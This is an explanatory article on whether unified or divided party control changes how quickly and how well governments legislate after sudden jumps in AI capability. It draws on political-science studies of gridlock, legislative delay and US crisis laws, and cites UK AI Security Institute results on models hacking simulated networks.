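# Unified Party Control and Government Responses to Sudden AI Capability Jumps

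## What are unified party control, an AI capability jump and a government response?

AI models sometimes gain a dangerous ability within a few months, such as breaking into a company's computer network without human help. A government that wants to limit the harm may then need new rules within days or weeks, but ordinary laws often take months or years. Supporters of unified party control, in which one party controls both the executive and the legislature, argue that it avoids gridlock, which should help at such a moment. Critics answer that it sidelines the people with the strongest motive to catch mistakes. Both could be right, because unified control may affect how fast a government makes laws, and that speed may affect how good the laws are. Evidence that unified governments legislate faster would not show whether their laws protect people better.

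Unified party control of the US federal government will end on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins. Republicans have held the presidency and both chambers of Congress since January 2025, but Democrats won the House of Representatives and the Senate in the elections of 3 November 2026. President Trump stays in office, and NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) describes the result as opening "a new era of divided government". The day after the vote, AP's *Democrats usher in new era with resounding sweep* (2026) reported that Democrats had won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats. A month later, Skinner's *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (2026) counted at least 259 of the 435 House seats for them, with three races undecided. The switch allows a comparison of government responses under unified and divided control, but a weak one, because the AI models of 2027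 will probably be far stronger than those of 2025.

### Who has to agree

Unified control, which Americans call a "trifecta", means that one party holds the executive and every legislative chamber that must approve a law. Under divided government, a party opposed to the executive holds at least one of those chambers. Divided government was rare in the US early in the 19th century but has become common since the 1970s. Lately, the US has alternated between unified and divided government every two years.

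| From January | President | House | Senate | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Republican | Republican | Republican | Unified |
| 2019 | Republican | Democratic | Republican | Divided |
| 2021 | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic, by the vice president's tie-breaking vote | Unified |
| 2023 | Democratic | Republican | Democratic | Divided |
| 2025 | Republican | Republican | Republican | Unified |
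| 2027 | Republican | Democratic | Democratic | Divided |

A new Congress meets on 3 January and a new president takes office on 20 January, so strictly speaking, the latest period of unified control runs from 20 January 2025 to 3 January 2027.

A party that controls the presidency, the House and the Senate still cannot pass whatever it likes, mainly because of the filibuster. Under this Senate practice, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to reach a final vote. Republicans had 53 senators in this period, so for most laws they needed seven votes from outside the party. The Senate can confirm nominees by simple majority, and can pass certain budget bills the same way through a special procedure called reconciliation. Senators made the filibuster rule themselves, and a determined majority could drop it.

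The veto is the president's power to refuse a bill that Congress has passed. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. In 2027, Democrats will be about 30 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate, counting the two independents who sit with them. NPR reported that Trump told an interviewer just before the election, "I'll become Mr. Veto", and added that "at some point we'll probably make deals".

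Executive action is an order, directive or rule that the president or an agency issues without new legislation. It can take effect in a day, but it cannot go beyond existing law, a court can block it, and the next president can usually undo it.

Political scientists use the term veto player for a person or body that must agree before a law can change. Counting veto players makes the American switch from unified to divided government look smaller than those labels suggest. Democratic senators could already block most bills under unified Republican control, and in 2027 Republican senators, backed by a Republican president, will be able to block most Democratic bills. Most laws need votes from both parties in either case. Control of the agenda will certainly change, since the majority in each chamber largely decides which bills get a hearing and a vote.

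In parliamentary systems, the closest match to unified control is a single-party majority in the lower house. That house can remove the government with a vote of no confidence, so a prime minister rarely faces the kind of standing opposition there that a president may face in Congress. Whether the government also needs a majority in the upper house depends on that house's powers. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop them, so a government with a majority in the House of Commons has unified control. Australia's Senate can reject bills outright, and Australian governments usually lack a majority in it.

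A coalition, in which two or more parties govern together, doesn't fit well as either unified or divided government. No opponent holds a chamber, but each partner can threaten to leave, which makes it a veto player inside the government. A minority government, whose party or parties hold fewer than half the seats, most resembles divided government, but it can look for new partners on each bill and may find them quickly.

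A one-party state such as China is a different case. Party control there never varies, so nobody can compare the country's lawmaking with and without it. China also lacks competitive elections, independent courts and a free press, and any of these absences might explain a quick response as well as party control does. Some of the usual signs of a bad law are also missing, since no court will strike it down and no rival party will come to power and repeal it.

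### A capability jump in numbers

A capability jump is a rise in what AI models can do that is large and quick enough to leave existing rules or defences inadequate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured an example in its hacking tests, in which frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time, try to take over simulated company networks that AISI builds.

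Taking full control of AISI's small network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps starting from reconnaissance, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos later solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

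AISI had meanwhile begun building harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 a run. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, at 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive. About seven months had passed since a model first beat the small network.

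Some conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. No defenders tried to stop the models, and a setup error gave them more starting access than the institute intended. The results still show that a hardened network alone is no longer a safe barrier against someone who has such a model without its safeguards. It is unclear whether a well-staffed security team would stop the same attack.

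Jumps in AI capability seem sudden partly because of how people measure success. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, modestly more than the 16 completed by the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But only Mythos Preview ever took over the whole network, which is the outcome that matters to a victim. A fairly smooth rise in skill can therefore be a sudden change for the people who have to respond to it.

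The rise has also sped up. AISI measures a "time horizon", the length of hacking task, in hours of human expert work, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have since exceeded that trend. If a law took a year from first draft to taking effect, models would by then handle tasks nearly three times as long as when drafting began at the slower rate, and nearly six times as long at the faster rate.

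Capability jumps can also spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In tests by AISI, these models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 evaluations. The institute cautions that this gap does not predict whether open models will match the more recent leaps. If they do, an order that binds only a few leading companies would delay wide access to those capabilities by only a matter of months.

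Much larger jumps are possible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. If research keeps producing gains at the rate they take from historical data, and no other bottleneck appears, they calculate that progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. The estimate rests on limited data and simplified models, and evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would prevent such a speed-up. No legislature could keep up by ordinary procedure, and Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

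### From evidence to a measure in force

Response time is the number of days from the first public evidence of a hazard to a measure in force against it. Choosing the starting date takes some judgement. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 and published its report on 1 December. In between, OpenAI released the model and gave it a "Critical" rating for cyber capability. Counting from the release gives a response time about two weeks longer than counting from the report, and British officials had seen results before either date.

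The time divides into four stages, and party control bears on them unequally.

A government must notice a capability jump before it can respond, and that depends mostly on technical staff, testing and access to companies. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use the relevant systems internally, where outsiders may see nothing, and that current reporting requirements either miss this use or don't specify what companies must report. Party control matters here mainly indirectly, because only a law can compel most reports. An opposition that controls a chamber can also hold hearings and demand documents, which might reveal a hazard sooner.

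In the deciding stage, officials judge whether the evidence justifies action and choose a policy tool. In a presidential system the executive can do this alone, while coalition partners have to agree among themselves. Under unified control, a president who wants to act can count on a friendlier legislature, but one who prefers to leave the industry alone may face less pressure from legislators of the same party.

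Party control should matter most at the legislative stage, because a new law needs the agreement of every veto player. But a government can skip this stage if the legislature has already granted a standing power, meaning legal authority that officials may use when stated conditions are met. The executive can then move straight from deciding to acting, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it ordered restrictions on Anthropic's models under export-control law. The more standing power an executive has, the less its response time should depend on which party controls the legislature.

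Putting a measure into force covers everything after the signature. Agencies write detailed rules, hire inspectors and issue guidance, companies comply, and courts may suspend the measure. Physical constraints can be the main obstacle. Chan and colleagues observe that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself while people must manufacture vaccines and deliver them one patient at a time. Party control affects this stage through money and staff. NPR notes that Democrats and Republicans in the next Congress will have to agree on 12 annual spending bills, and that any permanent cabinet secretary will need some Democratic votes in the Senate.

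### How to tell a good law from a bad one

Legislative quality means how well a law reduces the harm it targets, at what cost, and whether it lasts. This definition leads to five tests, which can give different results for the same law.

Harm reduced matters most and is the hardest to measure, because it requires a guess at what would have happened without the law. If no AI-assisted attack shuts down a hospital in the year after a new rule, the rule may have worked, or nobody may have tried. The downsides of a law include money spent on compliance, useful products that companies delay or withdraw, and freedoms that people lose. An AI law can also reduce safety, since the models that find security flaws for attackers also find them for the people who fix them.

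Whether a law survives in court is easier to observe. A law that judges strike down no longer protects anyone, but the ruling may reflect a clash between constitutional principles more than careless drafting. Later amendments and repeals are easy to count but also easy to misread, so the reasons for them matter more than their number. Legislators who amend a law within a year may be correcting a mistake or learning from experience, and a repeal after an election may reflect the new majority's views more than the quality of the law.

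The last criterion is ease of updating, which matters more than usual for AI. In April 2026 AISI warned that test networks without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart. If a statute written that month had defined a dangerous model as one able to finish The Last Ones, it would have set its threshold at the weakest of the institute's networks, and by November it would have treated Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra the same. An agency with power to change the test could move the threshold in weeks, but changing a test written into the statute takes another act of the legislature, which involves every veto player again.

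## Does unified party control speed up lawmaking in ordinary times?

Unified control speeds up American lawmaking a little in ordinary times, mostly for laws that the governing party already wants. Political scientists estimate that it adds about four major laws to each two-year Congress and takes roughly 60 days off the passage of an important bill. It can also slow lawmaking, because a party that holds the presidency and both chambers can keep a bill it dislikes from reaching a vote. Almost all of this research covers the US, where unified and divided government alternate often enough to compare them.

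### The legislators who decide

In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Stanford political scientist Keith Krehbiel made the best-known case that party control matters little. His model leaves parties out. Each legislator has a favourite policy on a line and supports a bill if it is closer to that policy than existing law is. To become law, a bill needs enough support to end a filibuster, and then either the president's signature or two-thirds of legislators voting to override a veto.

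In a simple model, Congress is one chamber of 100 legislators, ordered by how strictly they want the law to regulate AI. Legislator 1 wants the laxest law, legislator 100 the strictest, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. The president is at position 20 and so prefers light regulation.

Supporters of a stricter law can end a filibuster with the 60 votes of legislators 41 to 100, the strictest 60, but the president would veto almost any stricter law. Overriding the veto takes 67 votes, so they need everyone from legislator 34 up. If the existing law is already as strict as legislator 34 wants, or stricter, legislator 34 won't vote to tighten it and the override fails. Supporters of a laxer law need only legislators 1 to 60, because the president would sign what they pass. If the existing law is already as lax as legislator 60 wants, or laxer, legislator 60 will refuse and the bill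 fails.

No bill can therefore change a law that stands between 34 and 60, a range called the gridlock interval. Its calculation does not depend on which party holds the majority. An election that gives the other party a few more seats moves the boundaries by a few places. A president at 80 would shift the interval to between 41 and 67, which is just as wide. In Krehbiel's account, gridlock is normal under both unified and divided government. It ends when existing law drifts or is pushed outside the interval.

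A capability jump could do that. Suppose the law stands at 45 when a new generation of models arrives. Its text stays the same, but it covers so little of what the new models can do that it protects people only as well as a law at 25 would have before. Legislator 34 is nine places from 25 and would accept anything up to 43, which is equally far on the other side. Everyone stricter than legislator 34 also prefers 43 to 25, so supporters have the 67 votes they need to override the president and move the law to 43, close to the original 45.

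Congress's response depends on the size of the jump. If the law fell only from 45 to 36, it would still be inside the gridlock interval, and Congress could not change it even though protection had become noticeably worse. If it fell to 10, legislator 34 would accept anything up to 58. A bill at about 50, in the middle of the chamber, could then pass over a veto and leave the law stricter than it was before the jump. Small losses of protection can accumulate without any response until another moves the law out of the interval.

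The example simplifies a lot. Congress has two chambers, legislators trade votes across issues, and after a real capability jump people would disagree about how weak the existing law had become. If legislator 34 believed the law still worked as well as one at 36, the bill would die. Krehbiel's model also covers only which bills can pass, not how long they take. A bill that needs an override is surely slower than one the president wants. Its supporters have to find seven more votes, the president has ten days to decide, not counting Sundays, and both chambers must then vote again.

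### Who sets the agenda

The majority party's leaders in the US House control the committees and the calendar. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that these leaders use that power mainly to keep bills that most of their own members oppose from reaching a final vote. As evidence, Cox and McCubbins show that the majority party almost never loses a final vote on a bill, while the minority party often does.

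Suppose the majority party in the example consists of the 51 laxest legislators. Its median member, legislator 26, is almost perfectly content with a law that works as if it stood at 25, and would reject anything stricter than 27. So the leaders never schedule the bill, although 67 of the 100 legislators would vote for it.

A party of the 51 strictest legislators would bring the bill to the floor at once. Combining the two possible majorities with a lax president at 20 or a strict one at 80 gives four cases:

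| President | Majority party | Control | What happens to the law that now works as if at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | Lax | Unified | No vote, so it stays at 25 |
| Lax | Strict | Divided | Congress can override a veto and move it up to 43 |
| Strict | Strict | Unified | The president signs a law at 50 to 57 |
| Strict | Lax | Divided | No vote, so it stays at 25 |

In the third case, the middle of the chamber wants 50, and legislator 41, whose vote ends the filibuster, would accept at most 57. Unified control produces the strictest law when the governing party wants strict rules and no law when it doesn't. Divided government produces an intermediate law if the stricter party runs Congress. So unified control could make the response to a capability jump either faster or slower, and predicting which requires knowing what the governing party thinks about the hazard.

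Party leaders have less control over the agenda in practice than in theory. A majority of House members can force a vote against the leaders' wishes by signing a discharge petition, and Senate leaders have less control than House leaders. A president can also change position after a bad enough incident, and the party usually follows.

After January 2027 Democrats will set the agenda in both chambers, so Republican leaders will no longer be able to keep an AI bill off the floor. But even if Democrats vote together, they will need about four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and many more Republicans in both chambers to override a veto. Legislator 34 in the example will therefore be a Republican.

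### Counting laws

David Mayhew of Yale began the modern argument with *Divided We Govern* (1991). Scholars before him had mostly assumed that divided government meant deadlock. Mayhew listed the important laws that Congress had passed since 1947. *The Legislative Impact of Divided Government* (Edwards, Barrett and Peake, 1997) describes the two sweeps he used to compile the list. The first used judgements made at the time, especially the end-of-year reviews in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. The second used policy specialists' later judgements in books and articles.

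The list included 267 laws by 1990. Congress had passed an average of 12.8 of them per two-year term under unified government and 11.7 under divided government, a difference too small to mean much. Some individual terms were even harder to square with the old view that unified government passes more laws. Congress passed 22 important laws in 1969 and 1970, when Richard Nixon, a Republican, faced a Democratic Congress. It passed the same number in 1965 and 1966, under Lyndon Johnson's unified government at the height of the Great Society, and six in 1951 and 1952, under Harry Truman's unified government.

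Mayhew's null result did not hold up well. *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94* (Howell, Adler and colleagues, 2000) reanalyzed his list and found that his two sweeps follow different trends over time, so combining them hides the pattern in each. Divided government reduced the number of laws in the first sweep, which people at the time thought important, by about 30%. Laws that only later specialists picked out became more common under divided government. Howell and colleagues prefer the first sweep for studying the politics of Congress. It also seems the better choice for AI emergencies, because newspapers would notice a law that Congress passed in response to one.

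They then sorted all 17,663 public laws from 1945 to 1994 into four classes of importance. Divided government had no real effect on the number of laws that were important but short of landmark status, and it coincided with more trivial laws. This could explain why total counts of statutes show so little effect. In *Divided Government, Legislative Productivity, and Policy Change in the USA and France*, Baumgartner, Brouard and colleagues (2014) similarly found that unified governments in the US passed more important laws but about the same number of laws overall.

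Stephen Ansolabehere, Maxwell Palmer and Benjamin Schneer extended the count back to the first Congress of 1789 in *Divided Government and Significant Legislation* (2018). In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Are Divided Governments the Cause of Delays and Shutdowns?* (2019), Schneer said that divided government was associated with about three fewer significant acts per Congress over the whole period, with a gap of about one act before 1900 and about four after. Supermajorities in Congress were also associated with more significant acts, but the effect of party control remained after the researchers allowed for this. They found little sign that a newly unified government clears a backlog after years of deadlock.

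Schneer also stressed that party control explains little of the overall pattern. Congress was most productive from about 1927 to 1966 and has become less productive since, under both unified and divided government. Which president was in office explained more of the variation than whether the president's party ran Congress, though that may partly reflect the times in which each president served. The effect of four laws per Congress is real but small next to the long decline.

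These counts include only laws that passed, so they are a poor way to look for obstruction. Edwards and colleagues instead counted bills from 1947 to 1992 that Congress seriously considered and that would have been important if enacted, but that failed. They found 638, and the president had taken a position on 519 of them. They then split the 519 by whether the president supported or opposed the bill.

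Divided government added 6.7 failures per Congress among bills the president opposed, compared with Mayhew's average of about 12 important laws passed. It had no significant effect on the number of failures among bills the president supported. Presidents blocked 94% of the important legislation they opposed under divided government and 92% under unified government. The bills they supported failed 52% of the time under divided government and 54% under unified government. The additional failures came mainly from presidents opposing more of the important bills, 37% under divided government compared with 12% under unified government, because the other party was choosing which bills came up.

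This suggests that the 6.7 extra failures overstate how much divided government hinders lawmaking. Many of those bills would never have reached a hearing if the president's own party had run Congress, so they would not have been counted as failures. On these figures, a president who wanted an AI law would have about an even chance of getting it under either kind of control, and one who opposed it would nearly always stop it. But the figures come from a less polarised Congress, and the parties probably cooperate less now. In nearly every divided period that Edwards and colleagues studied, a Republican president faced a Democratic House, as one will from January 2027.

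They also compared the number of important bills that failed with the number that passed. Divided government raised the ratio of failures to laws passed by about 0.8, while a president's first two years in office lowered it by about 0.6. Unified government and a new presidency often coincide, which makes their effects hard to separate in simple comparisons. Bill Clinton, Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Donald Trump in both his terms all began with unified government and lost it at the next midterm. Some of the extra speed that people credit to party control in those years may come from a president's early momentum.

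Sarah Binder of the Brookings Institution used *New York Times* editorials to identify the prominent issues in each Congress, then calculated the share that ended without a law. Her book *Stalemate* (2003) confirms that divided government increases this share. But she found a larger effect from differences in policy views between the House and the Senate, as Birkhead (2016) notes in *State Budgetary Delays in an Era of Party Polarization*. The two chambers can disagree even under unified control, since senators represent whole states and face election every six years instead of every two.

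James Curry and Frances Lee doubt that majority parties have become much better at getting their way, even as they have grown more disciplined. *The Limits of Party* (2020) tracks the priorities that majority parties in Congress announced from 1985 onwards. The parties failed on roughly half of these, and when they succeeded they usually had considerable support from the minority. Disagreement within the majority party was a common reason for failure. In 2017, for example, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers and needed only a simple majority in the Senate to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act, but three Republican senators voted no and the bill failed 49 to 51.

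If most laws need votes from both parties, unified control can't save much time. A party that has spent years promising a partisan law may lose time by trying to pass it alone. This is one reason to expect that a bipartisan AI law could pass about as quickly after January 2027 as before.

At least one study found the opposite of the rest. Bernecker (2016), in *Divided we reform?*, found that US states were around 25% more likely to adopt a welfare reform under divided government between 1978 and 2010. His case studies suggest that the governor, senate and house competed for credit because welfare reform was popular and neither party wanted to leave it to the other. AI rules might attract the same kind of competition after a frightening incident, if voters cared enough and no strong lobby made it politically risky to claim credit.

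It is hard to know how far to trust these comparisons, because states and years with divided government may differ from the rest in other ways. Repetto and Sosa Andrés (2022), in *Divided Government and Polarization*, suspect that this is why published findings conflict. They compared states where close elections between 1950 and 2018 had tipped control one way or the other. Governors vetoed substantially more bills when the other party held the entire legislature, but not when each party held one chamber. Vetoes take time even when legislators override them, so this result fits the view that divided government slows lawmaking. Bernecker's finding is weaker evidence about delay in general, because it concerns one policy area and does not come from close elections, but it does show that the usual pattern has exceptions.

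### Counting days

A count of laws is a poor measure of speed because it gives a late law the same credit as a prompt one. Mayhew's list includes the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 as a success, but Edwards and colleagues cite the objection of James Sundquist, another scholar of divided government, that these came after a 13-year impasse, most of it under divided government. A count also treats a term in which Congress saw no need for new laws the same as one in which it wanted them and got stuck. Congress can pack dozens of changes into one large bill, as it did in 1981, and someone has to judge which laws are important. Counts usually cover a two-year Congress, which is far too long a period for studying responses to a hazard that calls for an answer within weeks.

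Hughes and Carlson (2015), in *Divided Government and Delay in the Legislative Process*, counted the days from introduction to final passage for more than 2,200 bills from 1949 to 2010. They chose the top quarter of bills by coverage in the *CQ Almanac*, a yearly record of Congress. If a bill never became law, they counted to the end of the two-year Congress.

Bills that never pass make it hard to calculate an average time to passage, since nobody knows how long they would have taken. Hughes and Carlson used a Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers use to study survival. It estimates the chance that a bill that hasn't yet passed becomes law on a given day, and how much divided government lowers that chance. Unpassed bills still provide evidence through the days they went without passing.

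Divided government delayed the enactment of important legislation by roughly 60 days. The delay was significant only when polarisation, the ideological distance between the parties, was medium or high. Polarisation alone did not slow bills down. Because the parties have moved further apart since the 1970s, the 60-day figure, an average over six decades, probably understates the delay that divided government causes today.

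A 60-day delay is long compared with the pace of AI. At the faster rate that AISI estimated, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete grows by about a third in that time. But the delay is short compared with the total time that important laws take. Hughes and Carlson point out that the Affordable Care Act took 187 days from introduction to signature, even though Democrats held the presidency and both chambers. Congress had also debated it for months before the bill was introduced. The study measures time only from a bill's introduction, so it misses any time that party control saves or adds while legislators decide whether to write one, a stage that could well be the longest for a new hazard.

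Hughes and Carlson's 60-day estimate is a correlation. Divided control is not randomly assigned, and bills may differ between divided and unified periods. Leaders in a divided Congress may hold back controversial bills they know will fail, which would make the measured delay too small. Or they may introduce bills early to make a public point, with little hope of passing them, which would make it too large.

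### Late budgets in the states

The strongest evidence that divided government causes delay comes from state budgets. Kirkland and Phillips (2018), in *Is divided government a cause of legislative delay?*, chose budgets because a state must pass one every year or every two years, before the new fiscal year starts. Researchers can therefore measure delay without guessing whether legislators wanted a law. About 19% of budgets were late between 1968 and 2010, according to Kirkland's interview with the Niskanen Center.

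States that elect divided governments may also be more prone to disputes over money, so comparing late budgets in divided and unified states can't by itself show whether divided government causes the delays. Kirkland and Phillips addressed this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. When an election is very close, whether the state ends up with a unified or divided government is nearly random, so states that narrowly elected a divided government should otherwise resemble those that narrowly avoided one.

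Party control of a state depends on separate elections for governor, state senate and lower house, sometimes held in different years. Kirkland and Phillips therefore simulated every election and shifted the statewide vote from one party to the other until control changed. The smallest shift needed to change control is the state's distance from the cut-off.

Kirkland and Phillips measured how close each state came to switching between unified and divided government, then looked for a sudden rise in late budgets at the point where unified government becomes divided. For example, if Republicans won everything in a state, but a swing to the Democrats of four points would have cost them the governorship, three points the senate and one point the lower house, that state was one point from divided government. If a state had a Democratic governor and a Republican legislature, and a two-point swing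 would have given Republicans the governorship, it was two points from unified government. Income, bargaining habits and most other influences should not change abruptly where unified government becomes divided, so a sudden rise in late budgets there would point to party control as the cause.

They found that states are more likely to pass their budgets late under divided government. Birkhead, citing a 2016 version of the work, puts the increase at 8 to 13 percent, which most likely means percentage points because the regression has a yes-or-no outcome. With 19% of budgets late overall, that would make roughly one budget in seven late under unified control and one in four under divided control. Divided government clearly raises the risk, but most states under it still finish on time.

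The finding applies most directly to states with close elections, since those states are at the cut-off. Other work using different data reached a similar conclusion. In *Late budgets*, Andersen, Lassen and Nielsen (2012) found that 23% of state budgets were late between 1988 and 2007, and named divided government and changing economic circumstances as the main causes. They explain the delay as a war of attrition, in which each side waits in the hope that the other will give in first. Good Authority's *Lessons from state governments about the government shutdown* notes that many of the late budgets were very late.

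If parties delay in order to outwait each other, the consequences of missing a deadline should matter, and Kirkland and Phillips found that they do. In states where the government shuts down if legislators miss the budget deadline, divided government made no clear difference to whether the budget was late. Voters dislike shutdowns, and legislators seem to fear being blamed for them. In states where missing the deadline does politicians little harm, divided government led to more delay. Kirkland and Phillips also found some evidence that divided government causes more delay where the parties are further apart, much as Hughes and Carlson found for Congress.

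Pennsylvania seems to fit the pattern. Kirkland, who comes from the state, recalls that legislators weakened its shutdown rule and that a very long delay followed. According to the Capital-Star, a Pennsylvania news outlet, late budgets were rare in the years before 2003, and Republicans held the governorship and both chambers for most of the preceding decade. Government has been divided for all but four years since, and the 2025 budget talks ran for 135 days. Over the past two decades, legislators have also taken about three times as long to agree on a budget in years without an election. The people the outlet interviewed said divided government was only one cause of the delays.

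Legislators can also get around a shutdown rule. Birkhead describes a case in Kansas in 2015, when a Republican governor and a Republican legislature could not agree on taxes. Without a budget, the state would have shut down on 7 June. The day before, the legislature declared all state employees essential, which spared them from unpaid leave, and it passed the budget on 12 June. Unified control did not prevent the dispute, which was within the party, and the deadline put much less pressure on legislators once they had removed the consequences of missing it.

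Federal agencies without funding must also stop most of their work, yet the longest shutdown in US history, 43 days in the autumn of 2025, happened under unified Republican control. The Brennan Center's *How To Get the Government Unstuck* (2025) treats it as a sign of growing gridlock. The main difference from the states is the filibuster, which meant Republicans needed Democratic votes for ordinary spending bills. In most states, a party with the governorship and both chambers can pass a budget on its own.

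A few months earlier the same Republicans had passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a very large tax and spending law, without any Democratic votes. They avoided the filibuster by using reconciliation, according to Manhattan Institute's *How to Fix the Senate’s Broken Budget Process* (2025). Within one year the same party passed a major law quickly and failed to keep the government open, and the number of Senate votes it needed explains much of the difference.

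In the worked example, reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority, would narrow the gridlock interval from 34–60 to 34–51. This would help the president's side, because only laxer laws would become easier to pass, since the president could still veto stricter ones.

Most AI safety rules have too little to do with taxes or spending to qualify for reconciliation, so they need 60 votes in the Senate whichever party is in charge. Congress can also ignore a capability jump without triggering a government shutdown. The most comparable states are therefore those where politicians suffer little for missing a deadline, and in those states divided government did cause delay. This comparison could stop fitting if a jump caused enough visible harm for voters to punish legislators who did nothing.

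## Does party control still matter once a crisis hits?

Party control seems to matter very little in the first weeks of a crisis. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2008 bank rescue and the largest COVID-19 relief law under divided government, each within seven weeks of the event that prompted it. Control matters again some months later, when the panic has eased and the parties resume disagreeing about money and regulation. A jump in AI capability may never prompt that early cooperation, because a test result by itself harms nobody.

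### Seven crisis laws

The table covers seven laws that Congress passed in response to a banking panic, a terrorist attack, a financial crisis and a pandemic. The trigger is the event after which hardly anyone in Washington denied there was an emergency, and choosing it is a judgement call. The introduction date is the day Congress received the text or proposal that developed into the law.

| Law | Trigger | Introduced | Signed | Days from trigger | Days from introduction | Control | Final votes |
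|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Banking Act | 14 Feb 1933, Michigan closes its banks | 9 Mar 1933 | 9 Mar 1933 | 23 | 0 | Unified | House voice vote; Senate 73–7 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | 11 Sep 2001, terrorist attacks | 23 Oct 2001 | 26 Oct 2001 | 45 | 3 | Divided | House 357–66; Senate 98–1 |
| Bank rescue | 15 Sep 2008, Lehman Brothers fails | 19 Sep 2008 | 3 Oct 2008 | 18 | 14 | Divided | House 205–228 on 29 Sep, then 263–171; Senate 74–25 |
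| Stimulus | 15 Sep 2008, as above | 26 Jan 2009 | 17 Feb 2009 | 155 | 22 | Unified | House 246–183; Senate 60–38 |
| Dodd-Frank Act | 15 Sep 2008, as above | 2 Dec 2009 | 21 Jul 2010 | 674 | 231 | Unified | House 237–192; Senate 60–39 |
| CARES Act | 11 Mar 2020, WHO declares a pandemic | 19 Mar 2020 | 27 Mar 2020 | 16 | 8 | Divided | House voice vote; Senate 96–0 |
| American Rescue Plan | 11 Mar 2020, as above | 24 Feb 2021 | 11 Mar 2021 | 365 | 15 | Unified | House 220–211; Senate 50–49 |

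The PATRIOT Act belongs with the divided cases because Senator James Jeffords had left the Republican Party in May 2001, shifting control of an evenly split Senate (Congressional Research Service, *Senate Organization in the 107th Congress*).

The divided governments look far quicker, but the comparison isn't fair. Their three laws took a median of 18 days from the trigger, compared with 260 days for the four laws under unified control. If the order of the seven laws were random, the divided governments would have done this well in only 2 of the 35 possible arrangements.

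Three of the four laws from unified governments were follow-ups. Congress passed the stimulus and Dodd-Frank, which rewrote the rules for banks, after the bank rescue had dealt with the immediate panic. The American Rescue Plan came a year after the CARES Act. The first responses took 16, 18, 23 and 45 days, and the only one from a unified government, in 1933, took 23.

Even the 1933 case is unclear. When Michigan closed its banks, Herbert Hoover, a defeated Republican president, still faced a Democratic House. When Franklin Roosevelt took office on 4 March, Democrats held 313 of the 435 House seats and 59 of the 96 Senate seats, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Party Divisions of the House of Representatives, 1789 to Present* and the U.S. Senate's *Party Division*. Five days later, Congress passed his banking bill on the day it arrived. The Senate debated it for less than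 seven hours and the House for less than two, according to Financial History (2023). Many members never had a chance to read it, according to Greene's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*.

Eighteen of the 23 days passed before the change of government, while frightened depositors kept withdrawing cash. Unified control may partly explain the sudden speed. But Roosevelt also had a fresh mandate, the panic had by then spread to every state, and Greene notes that Hoover's own Treasury staff had prepared the draft. Nobody can separate the effects of these factors using one case.

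Introduction dates can also be misleading, because Congress often puts an urgent law inside an old bill. The Library of Congress lists 9 March 2007 as the introduction date of H.R. 1424, which carried the bank rescue. Counting from that date gives 574 days instead of 14. The CARES Act also travelled in an old bill, from January 2019. Counting from introduction gives only three days for the PATRIOT Act, but the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism* (2001) shows that the two chambers had already passed similar versions on 11 and 12 October. Studies of delay that count from introduction, like Hughes and Carlson's, are probably least reliable for emergency laws.

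The choice of cases is a bigger problem than the dates. Every crisis in the table ended in a law, so the table can't show how often a crisis produces none. Posner and Vermeule's *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009) notes that Congress did not act during the bank panic of 1907, and that the banker J. P. Morgan organised a private rescue. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers at the time. The seven laws also come from only four crises, so they are not seven independent tests. The table does show that divided government can act within weeks, but not how likely it is to do so.

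### Two bills in the same week

The autumn of 2008 allows a better comparison, because Congress considered two economic bills within days of each other under the same divided government. On 26 September the House passed a stimulus bill of roughly $60 billion by 264 votes to 158. A motion to take up a similar bill in the Senate failed with 52 votes to 42, eight short of the 60 needed, and President George W. Bush had threatened a veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009 (P.L. 111-5)*. A week later Bush signed the $700 billion bank rescue.

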